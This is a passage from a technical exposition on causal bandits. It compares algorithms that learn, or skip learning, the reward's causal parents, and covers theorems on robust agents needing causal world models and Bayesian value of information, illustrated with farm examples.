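4. If the reward changes, remember the variable and keep only those candidates that are its descendants.
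5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no candidates remain. The last variable remembered is the parent.

Konobeev and colleagues derive the exact number of variables that RAPS sets on average:

Σ_X 1/|S_X|.

Here S_X contains X itself and every variable that is an ancestor of either X or the reward's parent, but not of both, counting each variable as its own ancestor. If we imagine the learner going through the variables in a random order, it has to set X only if X comes before everything else in S_X, which has probability 1/|S_X|.

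The formula gives very different results for different graphs. The table shows four graphs of 127 variables.

| Graph | Average number of variables set |
|---|---|
| A chain that starts at the reward's parent | 6.4 |
| A binary tree with the reward's parent at the root | 28.7 |
| No arrows between the variables | 64 |
| The reward's parent affects each of the other 126 directly | 127 |

In the last graph, setting one of the 126 children rules out only that child. Setting their parent changes the reward, but the learner must then check every child in case one is the reward's true parent. Konobeev and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm that sets one variable at a time can do better on this measure.

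When the reward has several parents, RAPS finds them one at a time. It holds the parents already found at fixed values while it searches for the next, because otherwise a variable's effect on the reward could be direct or could pass through one of those parents. If there are p parents, the final bandit has k^p arms instead of the k^N from setting all N variables together.

The guarantee is weaker than these counts suggest. The search term in the regret bound includes factors of k^(p+1) and log(N·k^N/δ), the second of which grows in proportion to N. The search term also grows with the inverse square of the smallest effect, a dependence that Konobeev and colleagues call the main limitation of their work. The bound covers only runs in which the search finds the right parents.

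In the main RAPS experiment, on a binary tree with 20 nodes and one to three parents, RAPS followed by UCB improved on UCB alone. A later paper, *Graph Learning Is Suboptimal in Causal Bandits*, proves that a learner need not identify the parents. It also tested RAPS for 10,000 rounds on graphs with eight variables and one parent. In that test, algorithms that skipped the search for parents had less than a twentieth of the regret of either RAPS or standard UCB.

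### Which hidden common causes matter

Both searches assume that there are no hidden common causes. If there are any, the learner needs the possibly optimal intervention sets (POMISs) instead of the parents. Elahi and colleagues work out exactly which hidden common causes the learner has to find, since missing one of these can make its regret grow in proportion to T.

Once the learner knows the arrows among the reward's ancestors, the procedure is as follows.

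1. Test every ancestor for a hidden common cause with the reward.
2. Take an ancestor Z that has none. Suppose the learner set Z's parents and every variable already known to share a hidden cause with Z, and work out the "territory" around the reward, as in the search for POMISs.
3. Test Z for a hidden common cause with each variable in that territory.
4. Add any hidden link to the graph, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are no new pairs to test.

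The third step is necessary because a hidden link would bring Z into the territory and could change the territory's border, which the learner uses to identify a POMIS. The learner can ignore other hidden links because they don't change the list.

The number of tests the learner can skip depends on the graph. Suppose the reward has ten ancestors, all of them parents with no arrows between them. If every parent shares a hidden cause with the reward, or none does, ten tests are enough. In the worst case, the first parent shares a hidden cause with the reward and each parent shares one with the next, so the learner must test all 55 pairs among the ten parents and the reward.

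Each test compares the outcome when the learner sets a variable to some value with the outcome when it only observes the variable at that value. A gap between the two, like the farmer's 0.70 for irrigation and 0.54 for naturally wet soil, shows that the variable and the outcome have a hidden common cause, provided that the learner holds the other parents of both fixed.

The seeing half of the test needs many samples, because the learner has to wait for a value to occur naturally. Let ε be the smallest effect of an ancestor, γ the smallest gap between doing and seeing, and η the smallest nonzero probability of any value. If ε and γ are equal, a test of ancestry takes about 8/ε² samples per setting and a test for a hidden cause about 16/(ηγ²), each multiplied by a logarithmic factor. Elahi and colleagues set ε and γ to 0.01 and η to 0.05 in their simulations, which gives 80,000 and 3.2 million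 samples before the logarithmic factors.

The number of samples needed for discovery grows only polynomially with the number of variables, while the number of possible interventions grows exponentially. With 20 binary variables that the learner can each set to 0, set to 1 or leave alone, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, arms. However, the number of POMISs can also grow exponentially in the worst case, and discovery doesn't prevent this.

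Elahi and colleagues compared their method with learning every hidden link among the reward's ancestors, using 50 random graphs per setting. Their method needed fewer samples, but its advantage shrank as hidden common causes became more frequent. Simulations of the whole algorithm with 10, 15 and 20 variables ran for around 100 million rounds, and the UCB stage converged quickly compared with the discovery stage. That many rounds might be feasible for a website with enormous traffic, but not for a farmer or a hospital.

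A learner can also stop learning the graph early and keep every intervention that might still be best. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) gives an algorithm that finds intervention sets that are possibly optimal in at least one graph in a Markov equivalence class, even with hidden common causes. This requires less causal discovery but may leave the bandit more arms to explore.

### Assuming a form for the equations

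So far the learner has assumed nothing about how causes combine, which can make the problem very hard. In *Additive Causal Bandits with Unknown Graph*, Malek, Aglietti and Chiappa (2023) consider a reward that is the same for every combination of its parents' values except one, where it is slightly higher. Trying other combinations doesn't help the learner find that one, except by ruling them out. They prove that the number of samples must grow in proportion to the number of combinations, which is 1,024 for ten binary parents and doubles with each further parent.

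An additive learner assumes that the reward is a sum of separate contributions from its parents, plus noise. If irrigation adds 0.2 to the yield and fertiliser adds 0.1, the two together must add 0.3. With ten variables that take four values each, the learner has to estimate only 40 contributions, instead of a separate average reward for each of about a million combinations.

The MODL algorithm sets every variable in every round. This cuts all the arrows between the variables, so only the reward's parents affect the reward, and the learner does not need to know which variables those are. In each phase, MODL tries the remaining values of each variable equally often and estimates their contributions by regression. It drops any value that is clearly worse than the best value of the same variable, then halves its error tolerance and starts the next phase. The sample bound is of the same order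 as if the learner could measure each variable's contribution separately, although it sees only their sum.

Variables that do not affect the reward are the hardest for MODL because all their values are equally good, so it has to keep measuring until it can rule out even a small difference.

Malek and colleagues tested MODL on 20 random models per setting, with 50 runs on each. On problems small enough for the comparison, a standard algorithm that treated every combination as a separate arm needed roughly 200 times as many samples as MODL. MODL also did substantially better than a version that looked for the parents first, and came closer to the performance of a version that was given the parents. This suggests that an additive learner loses little by not knowing the parents and would waste samples by searching for them. However, an additive model cannot represent interactions between variables,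 such as a fertiliser that works only on wet soil.

Additivity helps when the learner can fix variables at chosen values. Soft interventions, such as adding mulch, leave the arrows into a variable in place, so a change to a distant ancestor can still affect the reward even when the learner also intervenes further along the path. The best action may therefore involve many variables besides the reward's parents.

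*Linear Causal Bandits* (Yan and Tajer, 2024) handles this case by assuming linear effects. Each variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus noise, and a soft intervention replaces its usual weights with another set. With 20 variables there are about a million combinations of interventions, but at most 120 weights to learn if no variable has more than three parents.

Yan and Tajer's algorithm first intervenes on each variable alone and records which variables' averages shift, which gives the order of causes and effects. It then chooses each variable's parents with Lasso, a form of regression that sets weak weights to zero, and eliminates combinations of interventions that its estimates show to be inferior. If d is the largest number of parents any variable has and L is the number of arrows in the longest causal path, regret grows as (κd)^(L−1/2)·√T for a constant κ above 1, plus terms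 that do not grow with √T. Only these additional terms depend on the number of variables. Yan and Tajer also prove a lower bound of order d^(L−3/2)·√T, so long causal paths make the problem harder for any algorithm.

### Living with an imperfect graph

A learner may also do well with a graph that contains some errors. Peng, Zhang and Mitra (2024), in *Asymmetric Graph Error Control with Low Complexity in Causal Bandits*, also study linear models with soft interventions and find that missing arrows do more damage than spurious ones. A learner can give a spurious arrow a weight close to zero, but if it leaves out a real arrow, its predictions omit that effect.

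The method of Peng and colleagues therefore prioritizes not missing arrows. It also learns the arrows into each variable separately. Each variable is either under intervention or not, so if the learner spreads its rounds evenly, each of the variable's two sets of incoming arrows gets data from half of the rounds. Ten variables have 1,024 combinations of interventions, each with its own version of the graph. Learning each version separately would leave it with about a thousandth of the data. Over 100 random problems, Peng and colleagues report 85% more reward than existing approaches, but they have not derived how many samples the method needs.

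*Causal Bandit Over Unknown Graphs* (Zhao and Zhou, 2025) combines passive records with experiments and uses each to check the other, without trying to learn the graph. In the farmer's original records, adjusting for temperature changed the apparent effect of wet soil from −0.02 to +0.30. If a modest number of experiments with irrigation and rain covers show a difference near 0.30, she can conclude that adjusting for temperature gives the right answer and use her thousand seasons of records to make the estimate more precise.

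The BA-UCB algorithm does this for every variable in a linear model with normally distributed noise. It tries different sets of variables to adjust for, keeps those for which the passive estimate agrees with the experimental one, and combines the two estimates in a UCB score. With enough passive data, the main term of its regret bound no longer depends on the number of arms. The learner must still try every arm from time to time, but the regret this adds grows only with log T. In simulations with up to 50 variables, BA-UCB had lower regret than both standard UCB and CN-UCB.

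Zhao and Zhou extend the method to hidden common causes. No adjustment then works for some variables, so the learner has to rely on experiments alone for those. The regret bound gains a term that grows with the square root of the number of these variables.

BA-UCB can collect passive data in every round, and the regret calculation leaves out any reward lost by doing so. This is reasonable if the data come from old records or other people's fields. If the farmer has to leave her own field alone to collect them, she loses the extra harvest that a good intervention would have brought.

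### Which assumptions a learner can check

The guarantees rely on other assumptions instead of knowledge of the graph. One is faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only when the graph implies it. It fails if, for example, a fertiliser helps the crop directly but also feeds weeds that harm the crop by exactly the same amount.

| Method | Hidden common causes | Smallest effect | Faithfulness | Other main assumptions |
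|---|---|---|---|---|
| CN-UCB | None | Of each variable on its children, and of each ancestor on the reward | Yes | One parent of the reward; correct links at the start |
| RAPS | None | Of each variable on all its descendants, and of each ancestor on the reward | Not separately | None on the form of the equations |
| Elahi and colleagues | Allowed | Of each ancestor, and of each hidden cause | Yes | A limit on the number of links per variable |
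| MODL | None between the reward and its ancestors | Not needed to find a good action | No | Additive reward; the learner can set every variable |
| Yan and Tajer | None | Of each intervention on the average of every descendant | Not separately | Linear effects; a limit on the number of parents |
| BA-UCB | Allowed in the extended version | Of choosing a wrong adjustment | No | Linear effects; normal noise |

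The form of the equations is the easiest to check. A farmer who has measured the gains from irrigation and fertiliser separately can use both and see whether the combined gain equals their sum. The learner can also check whether the reward has only one parent by holding the parent it has found fixed and testing whether changing other variables still affects the reward.

Hidden common causes are harder to detect. Comparing the effects of intervening on a variable with what is seen by only observing it can reveal one, but this takes many samples, and finding no difference rules out only differences large enough to detect. Violations of faithfulness are also hard to detect. If the fertiliser's two effects cancel, the data look the same as if it had no effect. The farmer could discover the cancellation by pulling up the weeds, but only if she already suspected that they were involved.

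FOCUS also had to assume a minimum effect size, which no finite experiment can confirm. RAPS and the algorithm of Yan and Tajer assume a minimum for distant effects as well as direct ones. This is much more demanding because effects can shrink along a path. In a linear model, a chain of five arrows, each with a weight of 0.5, produces a combined effect of only about 0.03.

If CN-UCB intervenes on a distant ancestor of the reward and detects no change in the reward, it rules out everything downstream of that ancestor, including the reward's parent, even if the parent has a strong effect. A learner that sets its detection threshold too high can therefore miss the ancestor's weak effect and discard the best action without ever trying it.

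## When learning the graph costs reward

A search for the reward's parents can take up much of the horizon, and it can end with the learner discarding the best action. The usual argument for searching anyway goes as follows:

1. If there are no hidden common causes, no action beats setting the reward's parents to their best values.
2. The learner does not know which variables are the parents.
3. It must therefore identify the parents before it can settle on a best action.

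Both premises are true, but the conclusion does not follow. Suppose that yield depends directly on moisture and a nutrient, and that the farmer gets her best harvests by irrigating and fertilising. These treatments fix both moisture and the nutrient, and lime can affect the crop only through them, so adding lime does not change the yield. A farmer who happened to use all three treatments would have a best action without knowing which ones mattered. She would have a reason to find out only if lime cost money, and the standard bandit problem does not include such costs.

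MODL used the same fact for additive rewards. In *Graph Learning Is Suboptimal in Causal Bandits*, Shahverdikondori, Etesami and Kiyavash (2026) extend it to rewards of any form and prove that in some problems the learner has to give up reward to find the parents.

### An action that earns reward and reveals nothing

The proof uses a family of problems that is easiest to follow with four binary variables. Each variable is 0 unless something makes it 1. X1 and X2 affect X3 and X4, which become 1 only when X1 and X2 are both 1. Two of the four variables are the reward's parents. The reward has mean 1 if both parents equal 1 and mean 0 otherwise, with normal noise of variance 1. The learner sets two variables per round and knows everything except which of the six possible pairs are the parents.

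| Action | Resulting values of X1 to X4 | Mean reward if the parents are X1, X2 | If they are X1, X3 | If they are X3, X4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set X1 and X2 to 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set X1 and X3 to 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Set X3 and X4 to 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Setting X1 and X2 to 1 makes all four variables 1, so it earns the full reward whichever pair are the parents. A learner that took this action in every round would have no regret, but it would learn nothing about which pair are the parents, because the outcome would be the same either way.

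To identify the parents, the learner has to test the other pairs. If the parents are X3 and X4, setting those two to 1 also earns the full reward, so that test loses no reward. The conflict between exploration and exploitation is greatest when the parents are X1 and X2, because then no other action earns any reward.

A learner could try each of the 24 ways of setting two variables 100 times. After these 2,400 rounds, it could identify the parents with near certainty. But if the parents were X1 and X2, it would have missed 2,300 of the 2,400 rewards it could have earned.

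### How severe the conflict is

Let δ be the learner's highest chance of naming the wrong parents in any of the six problems. The proof implies that, when the parents are X1 and X2, the learner must on average test each of the other five pairs at least 2·log(1/(4δ)) times. A test of one pair provides no evidence about the others, so the required tests add up across the five pairs.

| Chance of error (δ) | Minimum tests per pair | Minimum reward lost |
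|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6.4 | 32 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 15.6 | 78 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 24.9 | 124 |

By the general theorem, if the chance of error falls as fast as exp(−T^α) as the number of rounds T grows, cumulative regret must grow at least as fast as T^α. Trying all actions equally often makes the chance of error fall exponentially in T, so α = 1. Any learner that matches this rate has regret proportional to T.

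This conflict is rarely severe, because few learners need such certainty. With α = 1/2 and 10,000 rounds, exp(−T^α) is below 10⁻⁴³. The theorem then requires regret of order √T, no more than the worst-case regret of a good bandit algorithm. Bubeck and colleagues found a relation of the same form between cumulative and simple regret, where the conflict was also severe only for learners that required extremely small errors.

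The theorem is therefore a weak reason not to look for the parents. A better reason is that the learner may do just as well without finding them.

### Running UCB on a random sample of arms

Shahverdikondori and colleagues first show that the learner can ignore any action that sets fewer variables than the maximum allowed. If the maximum is at least the number of parents, the learner can set all the parents and use any remaining places for other variables. If the maximum is smaller, the learner can set one more variable, the unset one that comes first in the causal order, without lowering the expected reward. When that variable is left unset, the expected reward is an average over the values it might take, and setting it to the best of those values does at least as well.

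Let n be the number of variables, ℓ the number of values each can take, m the number the learner can set at once, and k the number of parents. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If m is at least k, the share of actions that set every parent to its best value is

f = C(m, k) / (ℓ^k · C(n, k)).

The algorithm draws (1/f)·log √T actions at random, or takes all the actions if there are fewer than that, then runs UCB on them. It does not learn the graph.

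Suppose there are eight variables with three values each, the learner can set three at a time, and the reward has one parent. Of the 1,512 actions that set three variables, a random one includes the parent with probability 3/8 and gives it the best value with probability 1/3, so one action in eight is optimal. With a horizon of T = 10,000, log √T is about 4.6, and the algorithm draws 37 actions. The chance that none of them is optimal is (7/8)³⁷, or about 0.7%. That failure adds at most 10,000 to the regret, so the expected increase is at most about 70. UCB then has 37 arms to explore instead of 1,512, which lowers its worst-case regret bound by a factor of about 6.4.

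The size of the sample depends on how common the best actions are, not on how many actions there are in total.

| Variables | Values each | Set at once | Parents | Possible actions | Share sure to be optimal | Arms drawn (T = 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1,512 | 1 in 8 | 37 |
| 20 | 2 | 20 | 3 | 1,048,576 | 1 in 8 | 37 |
| 20 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 496,128 | 1 in 912 | 4,200 |
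| 20 | 2 | 20 | 10 | 1,048,576 | 1 in 1,024 | 4,716 |

In the second row, a learner that already knew the three parents would have eight arms to compare. Not knowing them raises the number to 37, which roughly doubles the regret bound. The third row is much harder because a learner that can set only five of the 20 variables will rarely set all three parents.

The method assumes there are no hidden common causes. It would fail in the exclusive-or example, where the best action sets only one of the two variables.

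### What knowing the graph would add

The worst-case regret of this algorithm, up to logarithmic factors, is

√(T · ℓ^k · C(n, k)/C(m, k)) if m is at least k, and √(T · ℓ^m · C(n, m)) if m is smaller.

Shahverdikondori and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same form, but with ℓ − 1 replacing ℓ in these expressions. The two bounds match, up to constants and logarithms, when each variable has many values compared with the number of parents. With binary variables, the bounds can differ by more. If a learner can set five of ten binary variables and the reward has five parents, the upper bound is about 5.7 times the lower one, so a better algorithm might exist.

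The lower bound applies even to a learner that knows every arrow among the non-reward variables. For any such graph, there are problems in which these arrows have almost no effect, so knowing them doesn't help. Knowing which variables are the reward's parents would help, but it adds little when the learner can set every variable at once, because the bound is then √(Tℓ^k) with or without this knowledge, apart from logarithmic factors.

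### When the number of parents is unknown

The algorithm needs the number of parents the reward has to choose its sample size. An estimate that is too low may lead it to draw too few actions and miss the best ones, while one that is too high makes it waste rounds on unnecessary arms.

No algorithm can entirely avoid the extra regret that comes from not knowing the number of parents. Suppose the learner can set all the variables, and compare problems with k₁ parents to problems with a larger number, k₂. The product of its worst-case regrets in the two cases must be at least of order T·ℓ^(k₂), where T is the number of rounds and ℓ is the number of values each variable can take. For example, with binary variables and ignoring constants and logarithms, a learner that knew the number of parents could achieve regret of about √(2T) with one parent and √(32T) with five. The product of these is 8T.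 Without that knowledge, the product must be at least 32T, so the learner must do worse in at least one of the cases.

A second algorithm incurs this penalty when there are many parents. It works in phases, each with half as many new random arms and twice as many rounds as the last. For the problem with eight variables and 10,000 rounds, it runs UCB on 128 arms for 2,048 rounds, then on 64 new arms for 4,096 rounds, and on 32 new arms for the remaining 3,856.

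A later phase may not include any of the best arms, so the algorithm also keeps a "mixture arm" from each earlier phase. Pulling it repeats an action drawn at random from those taken in that phase. If UCB did well in the first phase, that phase's mixture arm is nearly as good as the best arm found there, and the learner can fall back on it.

In the example with binary variables, this algorithm has the same regret as the informed learner when there is one parent and about four times as much when there are five. If the learner can set all the variables, no algorithm can improve the regret rate for one number of parents without worsening it for another, up to logarithmic factors.

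### What the experiments compared

In the test of RAPS described earlier, both of these algorithms had less than a twentieth of the regret of RAPS and standard UCB. The eight variables had three values each, and the gap was this large whether the learner could set three variables at a time or six.

This gain is much larger than the factor of 6.4 suggested by the bounds, and the random sample of arms may not account for all of it. The tested versions also shared data between arms. If a learner sets three variables and sees the other five, its reward counts as a result for all 56 actions that would have set three of the eight variables to the values that occurred. Standard UCB used each reward only for the arm it had pulled.

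This kind of sharing can mislead a learner, just as the farmer's passive records misled her. Shahverdikondori and colleagues acknowledge that sharing can cause high regret on some problems, although it helped on average in their simulations. The theoretical guarantees cover the versions without sharing.

Testing with a single parent gave RAPS its best case, because it repeats its search for each parent. Shahverdikondori and colleagues left RAPS out of the tests with more parents because its regret would have been too high. In those tests, which had ten binary variables and up to eight parents, the new algorithms still had lower regret than UCB.

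### Where the case against graph learning weakens

Shahverdikondori and colleagues call their type of four-variable construction intentionally degenerate, and they expect the conflict to be weaker when variables vary naturally. Suppose X3 drops to 0 in 5% of rounds even when X1 and X2 are both 1. A learner that takes the best action for 1,000 rounds will see this about 50 times. If the average reward in those rounds is still about 1, X3 is not a parent, and the learner has found this out without giving up any reward.

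But the learner can't use natural variation to learn about variables it holds fixed. If it always sets X1 and X2 to 1, it never sees what happens when one of them is 0. It can conclude that both are parents only if it rules out X3 and X4 and already knows there are two parents. In any case, the random-sample algorithm does not depend on the degenerate construction, so the learner would not need to know the parents even if it could identify them without losing reward.

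A second limitation is that the bounds describe the worst case. They show that for every graph there is some problem in which knowing the arrows between the other variables does not help, but it may help a lot in others. The random sample also doesn't reduce the number of arms when the learner can set only as many variables as the reward has parents. With 127 binary variables, one parent and one intervention at a time, the formula gives a sample size larger than the number of arms, so the algorithm runs UCB on all 254. If those variables form a chain that starts at the reward's parent, RAPS finds the parent after setting about six of them on average. When effects are strong enough to detect quickly, the search would gain much more reward than it loses.

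The result also requires no assumption about how causes combine. With ten binary parents among 20 variables, the algorithm draws 4,716 arms, so trying each one once takes almost half of a 10,000-round horizon. If the reward is additive, MODL has only 40 contributions to estimate and can learn them without identifying the parents. Yan and Tajer's algorithm, which assumes linear effects and uses soft interventions, estimates the graph as well. Shahverdikondori and colleagues restrict their claims to hard interventions. They conclude that researchers should look for realistic assumptions about the distributions, since the graph alone does little to improve the worst case.

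### When conditions change

All of these results concern the learner's performance on one task that never changes. Suppose the four-variable learner has been setting X1 and X2 to 1 and earning the full reward, and then the links from those two variables to X3 and X4 break. The reward stays the same if its parents are X1 and X2, but if they are any other pair, it falls to 0 and the learner doesn't know which variables to set instead. A learner that had already identified the parents could switch to setting them at once.

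Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a general version of this point. They consider an agent that sees some variables, makes a decision and receives a utility. The agent then faces many changes to its environment, called distribution shifts. It is told what has changed, but must act without retraining or experimenting. If it makes the best decision after every shift in a large enough set, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects its utility.

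The shifts in the theorem are local interventions, which change a variable's value by a rule that does not depend on other variables, such as fixing the value, flipping it or adding a constant. The shifts also include mixtures, in which one intervention happens with probability q and another with probability 1 − q.

An observer can use the mixtures to recover exact probabilities from the agent's decisions. Suppose an agent earns 1 for correctly predicting whether the soil will be wet or dry, and that sunny weather leaves the soil dry 70% of the time. An observer who does not know this figure tells the agent that the weather will be sunny, but that someone will flood the field with probability 1 − q. The soil will then be dry with probability 0.7q. As the observer makes flooding more likely, the agent's best prediction switches from dry to wet at q = 5/7, where 0.7q = 0.5. The observer sees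 the switch at that value of q and recovers the unknown figure by calculating 0.5/(5/7) = 0.7.

The observer can do the same for cloudy weather. If the soil is dry only 10% of the time under clouds, the agent predicts wet soil, and the observer mixes in an intervention that dries the field. The prediction switches when 0.9q = 0.5, so the observer can infer that the soil is wet 90% of the time. Since 70% and 10% differ, weather affects the soil. These probabilities come from an example in *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025). By working backwards from the utility, an observer can recover the causes of each variable in turn.

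Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and Everitt also prove an approximate version. If the agent's regret is at most δ after every shift, the observer can recover the probabilities with errors that grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. Weak arrows may be impossible to detect. Conversely, an agent with an approximately correct causal model can find a low-regret decision after any such shift.

### What the theorem assumes

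The theorem assumes that the best decision changes with the environment. Otherwise, an agent could be robust by always taking the same action. While the links were intact, the four-variable learner could succeed this way without knowing which variables were the parents, because the same action was best whichever they were.

To count as robust, the agent must also cope with interventions on every variable that affects its utility, including those it cannot observe, which is a demanding standard. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer shifts would still have to know part of the causal model, but they do not work out which part. They also exclude a negligible set of finely tuned environments, such as one where a variable changes how much the utility varies but not its average.

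Assuming that the agent is told what has changed makes the result more general, because coping with an unannounced shift is at least as hard and therefore requires the same knowledge.

The most serious restriction for reinforcement learning is that the agent's decision cannot affect the environment, which allows for a weather forecaster but excludes a farmer who irrigates. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes this restriction and applies its results to problems with many steps and partly hidden states. The shorter early version covers only agents that act optimally after every shift, and it requires the observer to know the utility function and which variables are directly connected to the decision.

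### Why passive data may not be enough

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. She cannot try out random decisions on them, so to assess them well she must already know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

The theorem also limits what a learner can achieve with passive data. Suppose a program predicts a disease from a symptom, using records that show only how often the two occur together. The same records could arise whether the disease causes the symptom or the symptom causes the disease. If a drug suppresses the symptom, the disease rate stays the same in the first case but may fall in the second. A program that predicts well in both cases must therefore represent which one causes the other.

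Without further assumptions, more passive data cannot settle whether the disease affects the symptom. Data from the changed environment sometimes can, even if they do not show who has the disease. If an intervention on the disease changes how often the symptom appears, the disease must affect the symptom. Richens and Everitt describe this as a causal discovery problem hidden in the problem of transferring what a program has learned to new conditions.

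### How much knowledge different tasks require

Later work shows that the necessary knowledge depends on what the agent has to do. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that faces many goals in one environment that does not change. If it does well at goals with many steps, an observer can recover the probability that each action leads from one state to another. For goals of up to n steps and a failure rate of at most δ relative to the best possible agent, the error in a probability P is at most

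√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5, goals of 201 steps and a 10% failure rate, this is about 0.05. The observer again looks for the point where the agent's choice switches, this time between betting that something will happen often and betting that it will happen rarely.

An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes can be optimal without encoding any of these probabilities. It needs to identify the best action, but not how much better that action is than the others. Bandit learners also choose actions for their immediate rewards, which fits the finding that they can succeed without the graph.

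Adapting to new environments requires more causal knowledge than adapting to new goals. A farmer with a model of how temperature and moisture change from one season to the next may be able to plan for any goal. But the model might not show whether temperature affects moisture within a season, which the farmer needs to know if someone starts heating the field.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) shows that good average performance on suitable tests is enough to recover the effects of actions, even if the agent sometimes acts at random. Such performance is not enough to recover what would have happened to the same individual under a different action, the kind of question that mattered in the casino. Nayebi also points out that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

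*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that has to work out from experience which environment it is in. The paper proves that the agent's memory must distinguish two environments if they require different actions in a state the agent has to pass through. If some action is good enough in both, the agent may not need to tell them apart. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) likewise argues that agents in complex environments often succeed with a completely wrong model of the parts that do not matter for their goals.

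### Learning before or after the change

These theorems establish what a robust agent must know, but not when a learner should give up reward to learn it. Richens and Everitt consider agents that must act well immediately after a shift. A learner that can still experiment after the shift can wait until then to learn it.

Suppose that all six pairs in the four-variable problem are equally likely to be the parents, and that rewards have no noise. If the learner tests the other five pairs while X1 and X2 still earn the full reward, it loses five rewards if none of them are the parents and two on average if one of them is. The expected loss is

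(1/6) × 5 + (5/6) × 2 = 2.5.

If the learner waits until the links break, it can try the six pairs in any order, and it will fail 2.5 times on average before it finds the right one. The expected loss is the same, but the learner incurs it only if the links break. If the chance of that is 20%, the learner loses an average of 0.5 rewards by waiting, instead of 2.5.

Waiting is therefore better when a failed test reduces reward by the same amount before and after the change. If a failure after the change reduces reward by ten times as much, as it might for the doctor in her new ward, waiting reduces reward by an average of 5, and the learner should identify the parents in advance. It should do so whenever the chance of the change is above 10%.

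## Putting a price on causal information

For the learner whose links might break, the right time to identify the parents depended on how likely the break was and how much reward the learner would lose by a later mistake. A Bayesian learner weighs every action this way. It holds a probability distribution over causal models, and it values an action by the reward it expects now plus the reward it expects in later rounds after learning from the outcome.

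Suppose the farmer can raise the level of a soil nutrient (X). She considers two causal graphs equally likely. In one, the nutrient affects only the crop, and in the other, it also feeds weeds that choke the crop. She could instead lime the soil (Z), which releases too little of the nutrient to change the harvest. A few weeds will sprout if the nutrient feeds them, so she will learn which graph is right either way. Her chances of a good harvest are as follows.

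| Action | If the nutrient affects only the crop | If it also feeds weeds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual treatment | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Add the nutrient, do(X=1) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Lime the soil, do(Z=1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

A greedy farmer chooses the usual treatment because it has the highest average. She learns nothing about the graph from it, so she repeats it forever. If the nutrient is harmless, she loses 0.3 of a good harvest every season without ever finding out.

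### The exact answer

Suppose first that weeds would also be visible after a full dose, so that adding the nutrient once settles which graph is correct. From then on she can choose the better of two treatments, which gives her 0.9 or 0.6 depending on the graph, and 0.75 on average. Over T seasons, trying the nutrient first is worth 0.55 + 0.75(T − 1), while the usual treatment is worth 0.6T. With one season left, trying the nutrient is worth 0.05 less than the usual treatment. With two, it is worth 1.30 against 1.20, so she should try it. She would learn the same thing by liming first, but over two seasons that is worth only 1.25.

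Now suppose that after a full dose the crop grows too thick for her to see any weeds, and she learns only whether the harvest was good. A good harvest raises the probability that the nutrient is harmless from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2) = 82%, and a bad one lowers it to 11%. After a good harvest she would add the nutrient again, with a 0.773 chance of success, and after a bad one she would return to the usual treatment. Over two seasons, this is worth

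0.55 + 0.55 × 0.773 + 0.45 × 0.60 = 1.245.

Liming is still worth 1.25, so it is now narrowly the best first action, even though it is not the best action under either graph. With three seasons its lead grows, with values of 2.00 against 1.96.

In general, let b be the learner's beliefs and V_n(b) the most reward it can expect from n remaining rounds. Then

V_n(b) = max over a of { r(b, a) + E[V_{n−1}(b′)] },

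where r(b, a) is the expected reward of action a, and b′ is what the learner will believe after seeing the outcome. The learner solves this backwards from the last round. Exploration needs no separate bonus, because the second term already contains the value of information.

The difficulty is the number of possible futures. Ortega and Braun (2013) point out in *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference* that the computation needed for a full search over T rounds grows like (actions × outcomes)^T. Three actions with two outcomes each give about 60 million histories over ten rounds and 3.7 × 10¹⁵ over twenty. The farmer doesn't have to search each history separately, because many of them lead her to the same belief, but a learner with beliefs about many graphs and effect sizes rarely reaches the same belief twice.

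The Gittins index solves ordinary bandits with discounted rewards exactly by scoring each arm separately. This works only if the arms are unrelated, so it fails when a causal model relates them. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, note that even storing the optimal policy is generally infeasible. Practical methods therefore approximate it.

### Thompson sampling over causal graphs

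Ortega and Braun apply Thompson sampling to causal hypotheses. The learner needs a predictive model and a best policy for each hypothesis. In each round it draws a hypothesis and follows that hypothesis's policy.

When the learner updates its beliefs, it has to treat its own action as an intervention. Ortega and Braun illustrate this with a device with a green light and a red light. One light influences the other, but the learner does not know which. Each is on half the time, and they match three quarters of the time. Seeing both lights on provides no evidence for either hypothesis, because both give that event the same probability.

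Suppose instead that the learner switches the green light on itself and then sees that the red light is on. The probability of the red light being on is 3/4 if green influences red. If red influences green, the switch cannot affect the red light, so the probability is 1/2. The learner should now give "green influences red" a probability of 0.75/(0.75 + 0.5) = 60%. A learner that treated its own switching as an observation would stay at 50% forever. In the simulations, with ten runs for each true direction, the learner found the direction with high confidence. By the probabilities above, reaching 95% takes somewhat more than 20 interventions on average.

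On the farm, Thompson sampling adds the nutrient in half of all seasons and uses the usual treatment in the other half, until it learns something about the graph. If one trial is enough to identify the graph, Thompson sampling loses an average of 0.35 of a harvest compared with a farmer who already knew the graph, while trying the nutrient immediately loses 0.20. Thompson sampling never limes the soil, because it only takes actions that are best under some hypothesis.

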